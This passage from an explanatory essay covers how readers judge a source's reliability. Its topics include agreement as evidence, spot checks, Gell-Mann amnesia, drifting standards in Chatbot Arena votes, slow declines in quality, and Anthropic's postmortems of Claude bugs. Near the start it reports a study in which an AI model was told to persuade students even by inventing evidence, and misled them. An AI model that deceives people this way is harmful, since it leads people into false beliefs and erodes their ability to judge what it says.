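| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
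| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers became much warier of an assistant that had misled them. When students didn't see them, the assistant's four errors made no significant difference to how wary they were. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was the one each student felt least sure about. On that question, the assistant persuaded 90% of students after giving four correct answers and 89% after giving four wrong ones.

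These results are consistent with the findings about dots, because Jones and colleagues deliberately removed the signal those participants had relied on. They chose the first four questions so that each student had been right about two and wrong about two, and had the assistant agree with the student on two of the four. This matches the first row of the table for the briefing, where the reader is right half the time and agreement is always 50%. The students also felt very sure of all four answers, so they could not judge the assistant better by giving more weight to their confident answers. People reading about their own work are presumably right more than half the time when they feel sure, so they should learn more from whether a text agrees with them.

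The students had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the first conversation of the experiment without feedback, before the assistant had a track record, it won 88% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Afterwards, students reported more errors from the assistant when it had been consistently wrong than when it had been consistently right. Yet they had been no more cautious with it in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been aware of a problem, but not enough to act on it. The assistant had also been told to be as persuasive as possible, even by inventing evidence, which an ordinary source would seldom do.

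### Is it a bias to trust those who agree?

It can be reasonable to trust people more because they agree with you, although Jaquiery and Yeung acknowledge that this can look circular. Suppose the manager knows that a port closed on Tuesday because her lorries were stuck outside it. If the briefing reports that the port stayed open, she has good reason to trust it less about ports she doesn't use. When the two disagree and she has strong grounds for her own view, the briefing is probably wrong.

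A reader who judges a source by what she already believes is reasoning in a circle if she uses the same agreement twice. Suppose she is 80% sure of a claim, and a briefing she thinks is right 70% of the time independently agrees. She can now be 90% sure of the claim, and she can also trust the briefing a little more. But if she then raises her confidence in the claim again because the briefing seems more reliable, she has counted the same evidence twice. Repeated over many claims, this would leave her very sure of her original opinions and very trusting of a source that shares them.

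If people treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, rather than simply liking it, they should rely on it less when they get better information. Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, but their earlier agreement with it had no significant effect. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants chose an agreeing adviser over a disagreeing one 63% of the time without feedback and 52% of the time with it, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one, people without feedback split about evenly, while those with feedback chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

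People seem to judge a source's reliability by whether it agrees with them mostly when they have nothing better to go on. They may still favor agreement when they do, since Pescetelli and Yeung's participants rated agreeing advisers somewhat higher even when a tone revealed their errors. But inferring reliability from agreement is sound only if the reader is right more often than not and doesn't share the source's mistakes, and she can't establish either from agreement alone.

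### Spot checks and the rule of three

A reader can look some claims up instead of relying on her own opinions. If her reference is always right, *p* is 1 and the rate of agreement equals the source's accuracy. But she will check only a few claims, and finding no errors in so few proves less than most people would guess.

If a source gets a share *e* of its claims wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians often set an upper limit on *e* at the value where this chance falls to 5%. Unless *n* is small, that limit is very nearly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the *rule of three*. If the manager checks 30 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 10%. If she checks only five, it could be 45%. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need to check 300 claims and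 find no errors, which would take ten hours at two minutes per claim.

Finding a single error among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%. Error rates are often low enough that a check of this size can find no errors. In the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues examined, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article. At that rate, a reader who compared 30 random sentences with their source articles would find no contradiction 47% of the time.

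The rule also assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. If a briefing's mistakes cluster, for instance because one contributor is careless, 30 claims from a single issue are weak evidence about other issues. She would learn more from one claim in each of 30 issues.

### Why familiar topics are not a random sample

Few readers choose which claims to check at random. They notice errors in the parts they happen to know about, and those parts may be easier or harder for the source to get right than the rest.

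Topics are often familiar because many people have written about them. Suppose a chatbot is right about 98% of claims on well-covered subjects and 80% of claims on obscure ones. A reader who compares 30 of its well-covered claims with what she knows has a 55% chance of finding no errors. If she finds none, she might use the rule of three to put the error rate below 10%, but that limit applies only to the kind of claim she checked. If she then asks about an unusual combination of medicines, the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong.

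Specialist knowledge can mislead in the other direction. A shipping broker may find three mistakes in a general newspaper's story about demurrage (the charge for keeping a ship too long in port), but the same reporter might have covered an election well. The broker also notices small errors that other readers would miss, such as a misused term that doesn't affect the story. She may be too harsh if she concludes that the whole newspaper is equally bad.

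People also mostly consult a source about things they don't know, so the claims they can check are the ones they least needed it for. Lu and Yin's participants judged the model on cases where people tend to feel sure, then applied that judgment to cases where people tend to feel unsure. The researchers warn that this goes wrong when a model performs differently on the two kinds of case.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

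In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described a different failure. A reader finds many mistakes in a newspaper article on a subject he knows well, then turns the page and reads the foreign news as if it were reliable, forgetting what he just learned. Crichton called this *Gell-Mann amnesia*, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it, and joked that a famous name would make the idea seem more important. He offered it as an anecdote, without data.

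Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people use what they already know to judge a source's reliability on questions they can't check. In Lu and Yin's study, participants who had often disagreed with the model on the first 20 cases relied on it less on the next ten. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who saw the correct answers also let their doubts about the assistant affect later questions, but only to a degree. In the first experiment, the assistant persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about, even though they knew it had been wrong four times out of four.

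In other results, people behaved more like Crichton's reader. In Ding and colleagues' study of citations, people who looked at an irrelevant link did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. The students who never saw the correct answers rated the assistant that had always been wrong as less accurate, but followed it just as readily. None of these experiments had people move from a subject they knew professionally to an unrelated one, as Crichton described.

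It is also unclear how much a reader who finds a bad article on his own subject should distrust the rest of the newspaper. Suppose he thinks the paper is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of its articles sound, or careless, with 60% sound. Before reading anything, he should expect 78% of its articles to be sound. If the same editors check everything, one bad article should lower his estimate for the foreign news to 64%. If the foreign desk has its own editors and its standards are unrelated to those of the rest of the paper, his estimate for the foreign news should stay at 78%.

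## How readers' standards change over time

A reader's standards may change over the months she follows a source. If a manager marks each weekly briefing out of ten and her marks fall from eight to six over a year, the briefing may have got worse or she may have become harder to please. She can't tell which from the marks alone. To separate the two, researchers keep the text the same and see whether people's verdicts on it change.

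### Judging against past experience

*Adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, explains how a standard can move without anyone deciding to move it. In this theory, people judge a thing against a reference level that pools their experience of similar things. In a simplified form:

verdict = quality of this text − average quality of the texts the reader has known

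Suppose a briefing is worth 70 on an invented scale, and the briefings the manager has read so far average 60. This one is 10 above her reference level, so she thinks it is good. She then reads better briefings from other publishers until her average reaches 75. If she reread the first briefing, it would be 5 below her reference level and she would think it was poor. Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory* (1965) makes the related prediction that whether a reader labels a text "good" or "poor" depends on where it ranks among the texts she has read.

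A reader's opinion of a source depends partly on what else she reads. If other texts of the same kind improve, a source that stays the same should seem to get worse.

### Votes on chatbots that had not changed

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on chatbots, whose users often complain that they are getting worse. The researchers used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, much as in Miroyan and colleagues' study, or vote that the two tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it. Some complaints are justified, because companies do change the model behind a product name. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only votes in which both models were fixed versions, such as dated releases that their makers present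 as unchanging. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

In their model of a vote, the two answers have qualities *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, as the voter perceives them, and the voter has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. She votes "both are bad" when

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

and otherwise chooses the better answer. If the answers seem worth 55 and 62 and her threshold is 60, the second one wins. If her threshold rises to 65, she rejects both, although she still thinks the second is better. Rejecting both is an *absolute verdict*, because she compares the answers with a standard she has in mind. Choosing between them is a *comparative verdict*.

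Chen and colleagues compared the votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. The table shows how the votes changed, in percentage points per month.

| Vote on the same pair | Whole period | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Stronger model chosen, when voters chose one | +0.13 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

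The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large given that it averaged 17.1%. It rose for all fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Throughout 2024, when voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time.

Verdicts comparing models were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few people voted on a small set of early models. The share levelled off from December, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024.

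The speed of the rise in rejections is also less certain than its direction. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that the site showed for only about two months, so the long trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

### Could something else explain the harsher votes?

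More rejections could mean that voters raised their threshold, or that they scrutinized answers more closely and so perceived lower quality in the same answer. The answers could also have been worse, for example because people asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues tested several such explanations.

| Rival explanation | Test | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Adjust for language, code, math and seven labels of difficulty | 1.63 |
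| Different questions | Use only easy, one-message requests in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
| A few very active voters | Leave out the most active 1% | 1.65 |

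All these rises are statistically significant, but the figure for models with stable answer length covers only 8 of the 40 models that the researchers checked. Answers from the other 32 grew longer or shorter over time, even after adjustment for the opponent, the language and the length of the request. Their makers may have changed some hidden setting, or people may have asked for different things. The smaller rise among the stable models suggests that such changes could account for part of the trend, though those models also differ from the rest in other ways.

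The published records don't include the text of the requests or answers, so the researchers relied on labels that another language model had assigned. They calculated that unrecorded features of the requests would need to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to cancel the trend. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the requests could explain, and it falls to 2.7 under a less favorable assumption.

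A change in who voted doesn't seem to explain the rise either. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, rejections still rose by 1.90 points a month. Among people who judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first vote for each month later they arrived. Using better chatbots elsewhere may have raised their standards.

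However, the site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole household, and a regular visitor on a new connection would count as a newcomer. The paper is also a preprint, and the voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots.

Encountering a strong model did not make people harsher on their next vote. This is consistent with people judging against a standard they form over long experience, but it doesn't prove that better chatbots raised that standard. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the votes equally well.

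The votes also can't show whether voters have raised their threshold or are reading more closely. The difference affects accuracy, because a voter who has learned to spot invented facts will reject more wrong answers, while one who has only become harder to impress will also reject more right ones.

Across the whole site, a model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

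### Correcting for the change

If readers' standards change in the same way for all models, votes on unchanged models should show how much to correct the votes on another model. Suppose readers reject 15% of pairs that include model X, and three months later they reject 21%. Over the same period, the rejection rate for pairs of other, unchanged models rises by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the 6-point rise leaves 1 point that may be related to X.

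Chen and colleagues applied this correction to 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that watched only its own model would usually have concluded that the model was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, although rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

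The method removes any change that affects all the models. This would include the effect of people asking harder questions in ways the labels missed, so the method's success is not separate proof that voters changed. Some drift may also be worth keeping. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

### Judges who become more lenient

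People who judge repeatedly can become easier to please. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018) found that ratings rose over time in a television dance contest, in university courses and in an experiment with short stories.

The same three judges gave 5,511 scores over 20 seasons of *Dancing with the Stars*, and their average scores rose season by season. The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* reports that guest judges' scores showed no such trend, which suggests that better dancing did not cause the rise. The rise also remained after O'Connor and Cheema allowed for the professional partners' experience.

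The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* reports that in records of 991 course sections, the average grade rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings of a course. General grade inflation did not explain the rise. In an experiment, 168 students read and rated one story a day, ten in all, over two weeks. They tended to rate each story more highly than the one before. Because the order was random, the later stories were no better on average than the earlier ones.

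The students said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but did not think their ratings had become more favorable. O'Connor and Cheema conclude that as judging gets easier, people mistake that ease for quality in what they are judging. This resembles the effect of processing fluency, except that the ease comes from the judge's practice rather than the writer's prose. Shuffling the order of the stories keeps the group's averages from favoring any one story, but each reader still becomes more generous over time.

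Experience seems to have had the opposite effect on Chatbot Arena. People who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to vote "both are bad" than less experienced people voting in the same month. The people who kept coming back may have been more critical to begin with. They had also seen many more chatbot answers while chatbots were improving quickly, which may have raised their standards. The average quality of the students' shuffled stories stayed the same, so the growing ease of rating them could have had more influence on the students' ratings.

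### When bad examples become rare

People's standards can also become stricter when they see fewer bad examples. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to approve each of 240 proposed studies. After the first 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start, while participants who saw a steady mix did not change.

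People's standards also shifted when they judged whether faces were threatening or whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. Warning them did not stop this, and neither did paying them to be consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue. The first dot experiment had only 21 participants, but the effect appeared in all seven studies.

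Similarly, a manager whose briefings seldom contain a serious error might begin to count a clumsy heading as one. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the category is for. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, gives two examples in Medical Xpress' *'Prevalence induced concept change' causes people to re-define problems* (2018). An emergency doctor should make a patient with a broken arm wait if the room is full of gunshot victims, but not on a quiet Sunday. A radiologist should not start to find tumors in healthy tissue because real ones have become rare. The standard for "worth reading this week" can reasonably change, like the doctor's, because it depends on what else there is to read, but the standard for "contains a wrong figure" should stay fixed.

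Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes research in which the direction of the effect depended partly on whether people got feedback after each judgement. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they were told after each picture whether they had been right, those who saw few diseased lesions became less willing to call a lesion diseased. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and the averages shifted slightly in the other direction, though not significantly.

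One explanation is that people learn from feedback how rare the target is, and therefore how often an alarm will be false. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* reviews experiments in which short periods with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again. Readers who can't check a text get no such feedback, so their idea of a bad text is more likely to widen as bad texts become rare. The weak result for skin lesions suggests that the change may be small.

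### Essay markers and anchor essays

Organizations that mark many essays have to keep their standards steady so that a student's score does not depend on when a rater reads her essay. They call the problem *rater drift*, which *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* defines as a change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. *Anchor essays*, which show what each score looks like, give raters a fixed comparison. Raters for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, must also accurately score a calibration set of essays before they can mark.

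Another precaution is to have current raters mark some old essays again. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of essays can make standards seem to have changed when they haven't, or hide a real change. Suppose that half of all essays deserve a pass, and that every rater, then and now, judges 80% of essays correctly. Of 100 essays that a rater passed two years ago, 80 deserved it and 20 did not. If those 100 were marked again, a rater today with the same standard would pass 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, or 68 in all, and raters would seem to have become much stricter.

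Researchers can check whether standards have changed by comparing later rescoring with a second rater's scores from the time. If 68 of every 100 essays that the first rater passed also pass on rescoring, and the second rater had passed the same proportion, standards have not changed. Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations show that comparisons of this kind can detect real drift without being misled by how the essays were selected.

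With such controls, drift can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters in one large testing program became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points. The study doesn't show how much the anchors contributed, because no group of raters worked without them.

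### What decides the direction

These studies suggest that judges' standards rise when the surrounding texts improve and fall when they get worse. When the quality of the surrounding texts stays the same, judges may become more generous with practice. Fixed examples should weaken both effects, because judges can compare a text with the examples and not only with what they remember.

This account fits the results, but nobody designed the studies to test it as a whole. The studies differ in task, judges and scale, and other pressures may also affect ratings. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labor market where clients' ratings of workers rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. They propose a more direct experiment, in which people would use either stronger or weaker AI for a while and then rate the same saved pairs of answers.

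### Why comparisons drift less

A reader who compares two texts side by side doesn't need to remember a standard. In the terms of the threshold model, she judges one text by *q*ₐ − *r* and the other by *q*ᵦ − *r*. When she compares them, the threshold cancels out:

(*q*ₐ − *r*) − (*q*ᵦ − *r*) = *q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ

A reader's threshold for accepting a text could double without changing which of two texts she prefers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described comparative judgement in these general terms in 1927, and it would explain why voters in 2024 kept favoring the stronger model while increasingly rejecting both answers. The equation guarantees a stable preference within each pair of answers, but not a stable share of wins. As the threshold rises, voters reject both answers in some comparisons where they would previously have picked a winner. The stronger model's share of wins stays the same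 only if it would have won those comparisons about as often as the rest.

The threshold also cancels out only if a change in standards affects both texts equally. But readers may start to care about different things. If the manager comes to value brevity over detail, for example, she may reverse her earlier preference between two briefings.

In *Stable aesthetic standards delusion*, Carbon and Hesslinger found such a reversal in how people rated paintings. They had 31 people study either the Louvre's *Mona Lisa* or the Prado's brighter copy for ten minutes, then rate the artistic quality of 49 computer-made blends of the two. Each group gave higher ratings to blends closer to the version it had studied. A change in strictness alone would have moved all the ratings in the same direction. Studying the two paintings side by side reduced the difference between the groups but did not remove it.

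By comparing two summaries, the manager can learn which is better, but not whether either is good enough to act on, which readers often need to know. If she has only one summary, she has nothing to compare it with.

### Perceived decline without measured decline

People can also believe that something has got worse when neither it nor their judgments of it have changed much. The best-documented case is about morals rather than text. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, a majority said morals had declined, and respondents were about as likely to say so in early surveys as in late ones.

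The researchers then looked at 107 questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before. More than four million people had answered these between 1965 and 2020. If morals had declined over that period, the answers should have got worse, but the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

A change in standards could hide a real decline. If people expected less kindness each year, they might keep calling their neighbors kind even as those neighbors became less kind. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of the questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a line, whose meaning is unlikely to have changed. There is also some evidence from behavior. In laboratory games where players can cooperate or be selfish, cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. People whom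 the researchers paid for accurate estimates of the change guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points, according to Dolan (2023), in *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion*.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks bad and the past looks better than it was. As this explanation predicts, people saw no decline in the years before they were born, and they thought the individuals they knew personally had improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

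Something similar could happen with text. A reader may remember the best newspaper articles of twenty years ago, forget the dull ones, and see today's worst articles because people share them to complain. She could then sincerely report a decline even if she would rate today's paper as highly as she rated the paper back then. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, did judge unchanged models more harshly over time. A complaint of decline would not show in either case that the text had got worse.

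## Whether a gradual fall in quality is noticed

Readers can also fail to complain when a text really is getting worse, especially if it gets worse slowly.

Suppose 5% of the claims in the manager's briefing are wrong when she subscribes, and this share rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month. After two years it has more than doubled, to 11%, but no issue was clearly worse than the one before.

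### Why small steps hide a large fall

Even someone who could check any claim would struggle to see the change from one month to the next. The table shows how many claims she would have to check in each of two months for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm (one-sided test).

| Months compared | Error rates | Claims to check in each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5% and 5.25% | About 96,000 |
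| 0 and 6 | 5% and 6.5% | About 3,000 |
| 0 and 12 | 5% and 8% | About 830 |
| 0 and 24 | 5% and 11% | About 250 |

For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number in each month is roughly:

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers fall so quickly because the formula squares the gap between the two error rates. If she checked only 250 claims in each of two consecutive months, she would detect the rise about 6% of the time, barely more often than she would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed.

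The comparison with month 0 is easy, but only if she still has that month's issues. Remembering that she liked them isn't enough, because she needs the text to count the errors. She also has to be able to check the claims. If she could only compare them with her own opinions, and those were right 70% of the time, agreement would be a much weaker signal of accuracy, and she would need about 4,800 claims from each month instead of 250.

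Most readers probably compare a text with what they have read lately. If quality falls at a steady rate, the gap they could perceive is then:

gap = fall per month × average age of the reference in months

Suppose the manager's idea of a normal issue comes from the previous six months. Those issues are 3.5 months old on average, so the current error rate is about 0.9 points above what she thinks of as normal. The gap is the same in month 24 as in month 10, and it would stay the same if the decline went on for ten years.

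### Adding up small changes

Statisticians can detect a slow change early with a *cumulative-sum control chart*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page described in 1954. An inspector keeps a running total of how far each result departs from normal. Small departures in the same direction add up, while random ones tend to cancel out.

Suppose the manager checks 100 claims a month and knows that five errors are normal. Each month she updates her total like this:

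new total = old total + errors found − 6

If the result is negative, she sets it to zero. While the error rate stays at 5%, an average month lowers the total by one, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the rate passes 6%, the total tends to grow. If she investigates when the total exceeds 10, and every month's count exactly matches that month's error rate, she will investigate in month 13, when the rate is 8.25%. She might well have ignored that month's count by itself, since eight or more errors in 100 would occur by chance about one month in eight at the old rate. Real counts vary, so the alarm could come earlier or later. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

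The method depends on knowing the normal number of errors. If she starts the chart in month 12 and takes that month's eight errors as normal, she will never learn about the first year's decline. Continually updating the normal level from the previous six months is even worse. The average month would then have 0.9 more errors than "normal", which is less than the one extra error the chart allows for, so the total would keep returning to zero as the briefing got steadily worse.

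### Slow changes in pictures, fisheries and weather

People do not keep a running total of quality as they read, and research on other gradual changes suggests that they can miss large ones. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) asked people to find the one thing that changed in each photograph. An object such as a chimney might fade away over 12 seconds, or part of the picture might slowly change color. Other groups saw the same changes happen instantly or during a quarter-second blank screen.

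| How the change happened | Added or removed objects found | Color changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Not shown, so people had to guess the place | 16% | 20% |

Each group had only 9 to 13 people, but the difference between instant and gradual changes is very large. Participants also knew something would change and were looking for it. Bigger changes were not reliably easier to find.

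People found more color changes when a blank screen hid the moment of change than when they could watch it happen, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Simons and colleagues suggest that people who watch a scene continuously expect any change to catch their attention, so they don't try to remember how the scene looked at the start. One person in a pilot study worked out a better method. She studied the picture at the beginning, closed her eyes until the end, and then looked for what was different. The manager could use the same method by comparing month 24 with month 0.

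The experiment shows that people can miss a gradual change that would be obvious as a single jump. The change took only seconds, though, and the rest of the picture stayed the same. A weekly briefing has different content each time, so its quality is not the only thing that changes. A reader who can't check the claims might also miss a rise in errors from 5% to 11%, even if it happened overnight. Readers of text therefore seem less likely than these participants to notice a gradual change, although they have much more time.

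In 1995 the marine biologist Daniel Pauly observed that many fisheries researchers judged fish stocks against data from the start of their own careers. As stocks fell over decades, each generation treated the smaller stocks it started with as normal. Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We So Often Don't Notice Long-Term—and Worrisome—Trends* gives the example of the whooping crane. The United States has around 600 of these birds now, which is a large recovery from about 20 in the 1940s, but there may have been 1,500 in the late 1800s and many more before that.

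*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports the same difference between generations of fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older beach-net fishermen, 73% recognized one species of shark as overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there.

This part of the analogy applies fairly well to text. Someone who joins the manager's company in month 24 and starts reading the briefing has no reason to think that an 11% error rate is unusual. But most of the older fishermen noticed the decline because they could see how many sharks were in their nets. Since the manager can't see how many errors are in her briefing, she may be no better informed after two years of reading it than the new colleague.

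One person's idea of normal can also change within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to 1981. People posted more about the weather when cold weather was colder than usual for the place and season, but stopped doing so after more than five years in a row of such cold. This suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced about two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

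People did not seem to have adapted to the extreme temperatures, however. They had stopped remarking on the temperature, but their mood in posts about other subjects was still worse in extreme weather, even after five to ten years of it. An increasingly inaccurate briefing could likewise keep misleading readers long after they had stopped complaining.

A count of posts is only an indirect measure of what people notice, since someone may notice the cold without posting about it. The estimate of two to eight years also comes only from cold weather, because the results for hot weather were less precise. A reader with so long a memory would be well protected against a decline as fast as the briefing's. If her reference were four years old, the error rate would be 12 points above it. But people feel the cold directly and can remember a mild winter, while a reader has no comparable experience of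 an error rate, so her reference may not last as long.

### When the text stays coherent

A reader who can't count a source's errors might hope that the source will start to contradict itself as it becomes less accurate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether measures of consistency fall along with accuracy. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 messages, in which they had to track things like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. For example, one message might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates, and a later one might ask how many it now held. A separate program worked out the correct answer to every question.

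All three models fell from about 60% correct at the start to about 10% after 20 messages. The full set of measures is available only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | What it captures | Messages 1–5 | Messages 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer is correct | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Repeated attempts give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
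| Coherence | Each step of the reasoning fits with the one before | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Repeated attempts resemble each other in wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell much less than accuracy, and long after most of the drop in accuracy. It even rose for a while as accuracy halved. Coherence barely changed, and the model's repeated answers became more alike as they became less accurate.

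This makes sense if the model recorded a wrong number early on. Suppose it recorded 30 crates in warehouse B when there were actually 70. If 10 crates leave, it will answer 20 every time someone asks, because it subtracts correctly from the wrong starting number.

The decline took place within a conversation rather than over months, no human readers judged the answers, and the models were much less capable than current ones. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that readers could rely on contradictions as a warning. A reader who carefully checked whether each answer made sense would have been using something close to the coherence measure.

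Control charts didn't help much either. Accuracy began falling with the first messages, even in conversations designed to be equally difficult throughout, so the researcher had no period of normal performance from which to set the charts. In further tests, the researcher prevented this early collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the current stock with each message. Charts of coherence then detected fewer than half of the deliberate increases in difficulty, and usually later than charts of accuracy did.

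Şenol also calculated how far accuracy must fall before the drop can be reliably detected from a single conversation. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and a monitor checks the average of its last 20 answers. Accuracy has to drop by about 24 points for a single check to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Pooling six conversations reduces the required drop to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. Checking repeatedly raises the required drop, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. An organization that can see many people's conversations is therefore much better able to detect a decline than any one of those people, provided it has some way to tell which answers were right.

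### Errors that few readers could recognize

Poor text sometimes goes unnoticed because hardly any of its readers know enough to object. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large share of the articles on Scots Wikipedia. He had started about seven years earlier, at age 12, and many of his articles were essentially English with the spelling changed to look Scots. A fluent speaker could see the problem quickly, but other readers could easily have taken the strange spellings for real Scots.

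In 2025 journalists reported a similar problem in Wikipedia editions in other small languages. People who did not speak the language had added machine translations without correcting them, and few readers could judge the result.

Many of these articles were poor from the day they appeared, so these were not gradual falls in quality. But the cases show that a poor text can be public for years without being exposed. If an article has 50 readers, each has a 10% chance of checking it, and only one reader in a hundred could recognize the fault, the chance that any of them finds it is about 5%.

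### When users were right but could not prove it

Users of AI systems have also noticed real declines that the developers at first failed to confirm. In early August 2025, people began to report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company found these reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It eventually found three bugs. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also complained. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes those complaints to three other changes.

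| What changed | When | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | From August 5, 2025, with a fix from September 4 | Worse answers, with no sign of the cause |
| A wrong setting disrupted the choice of words | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious mistakes in code |
| A fault sometimes removed the most likely next word | Late August to early September 2025, longer for one model | A request that worked once and failed the next time |
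| The tool reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A tool that seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction told the model to be brief | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Worse code |

None of these was a slow decline like the briefing's, but the server problem grew in stages. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 then sent far more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

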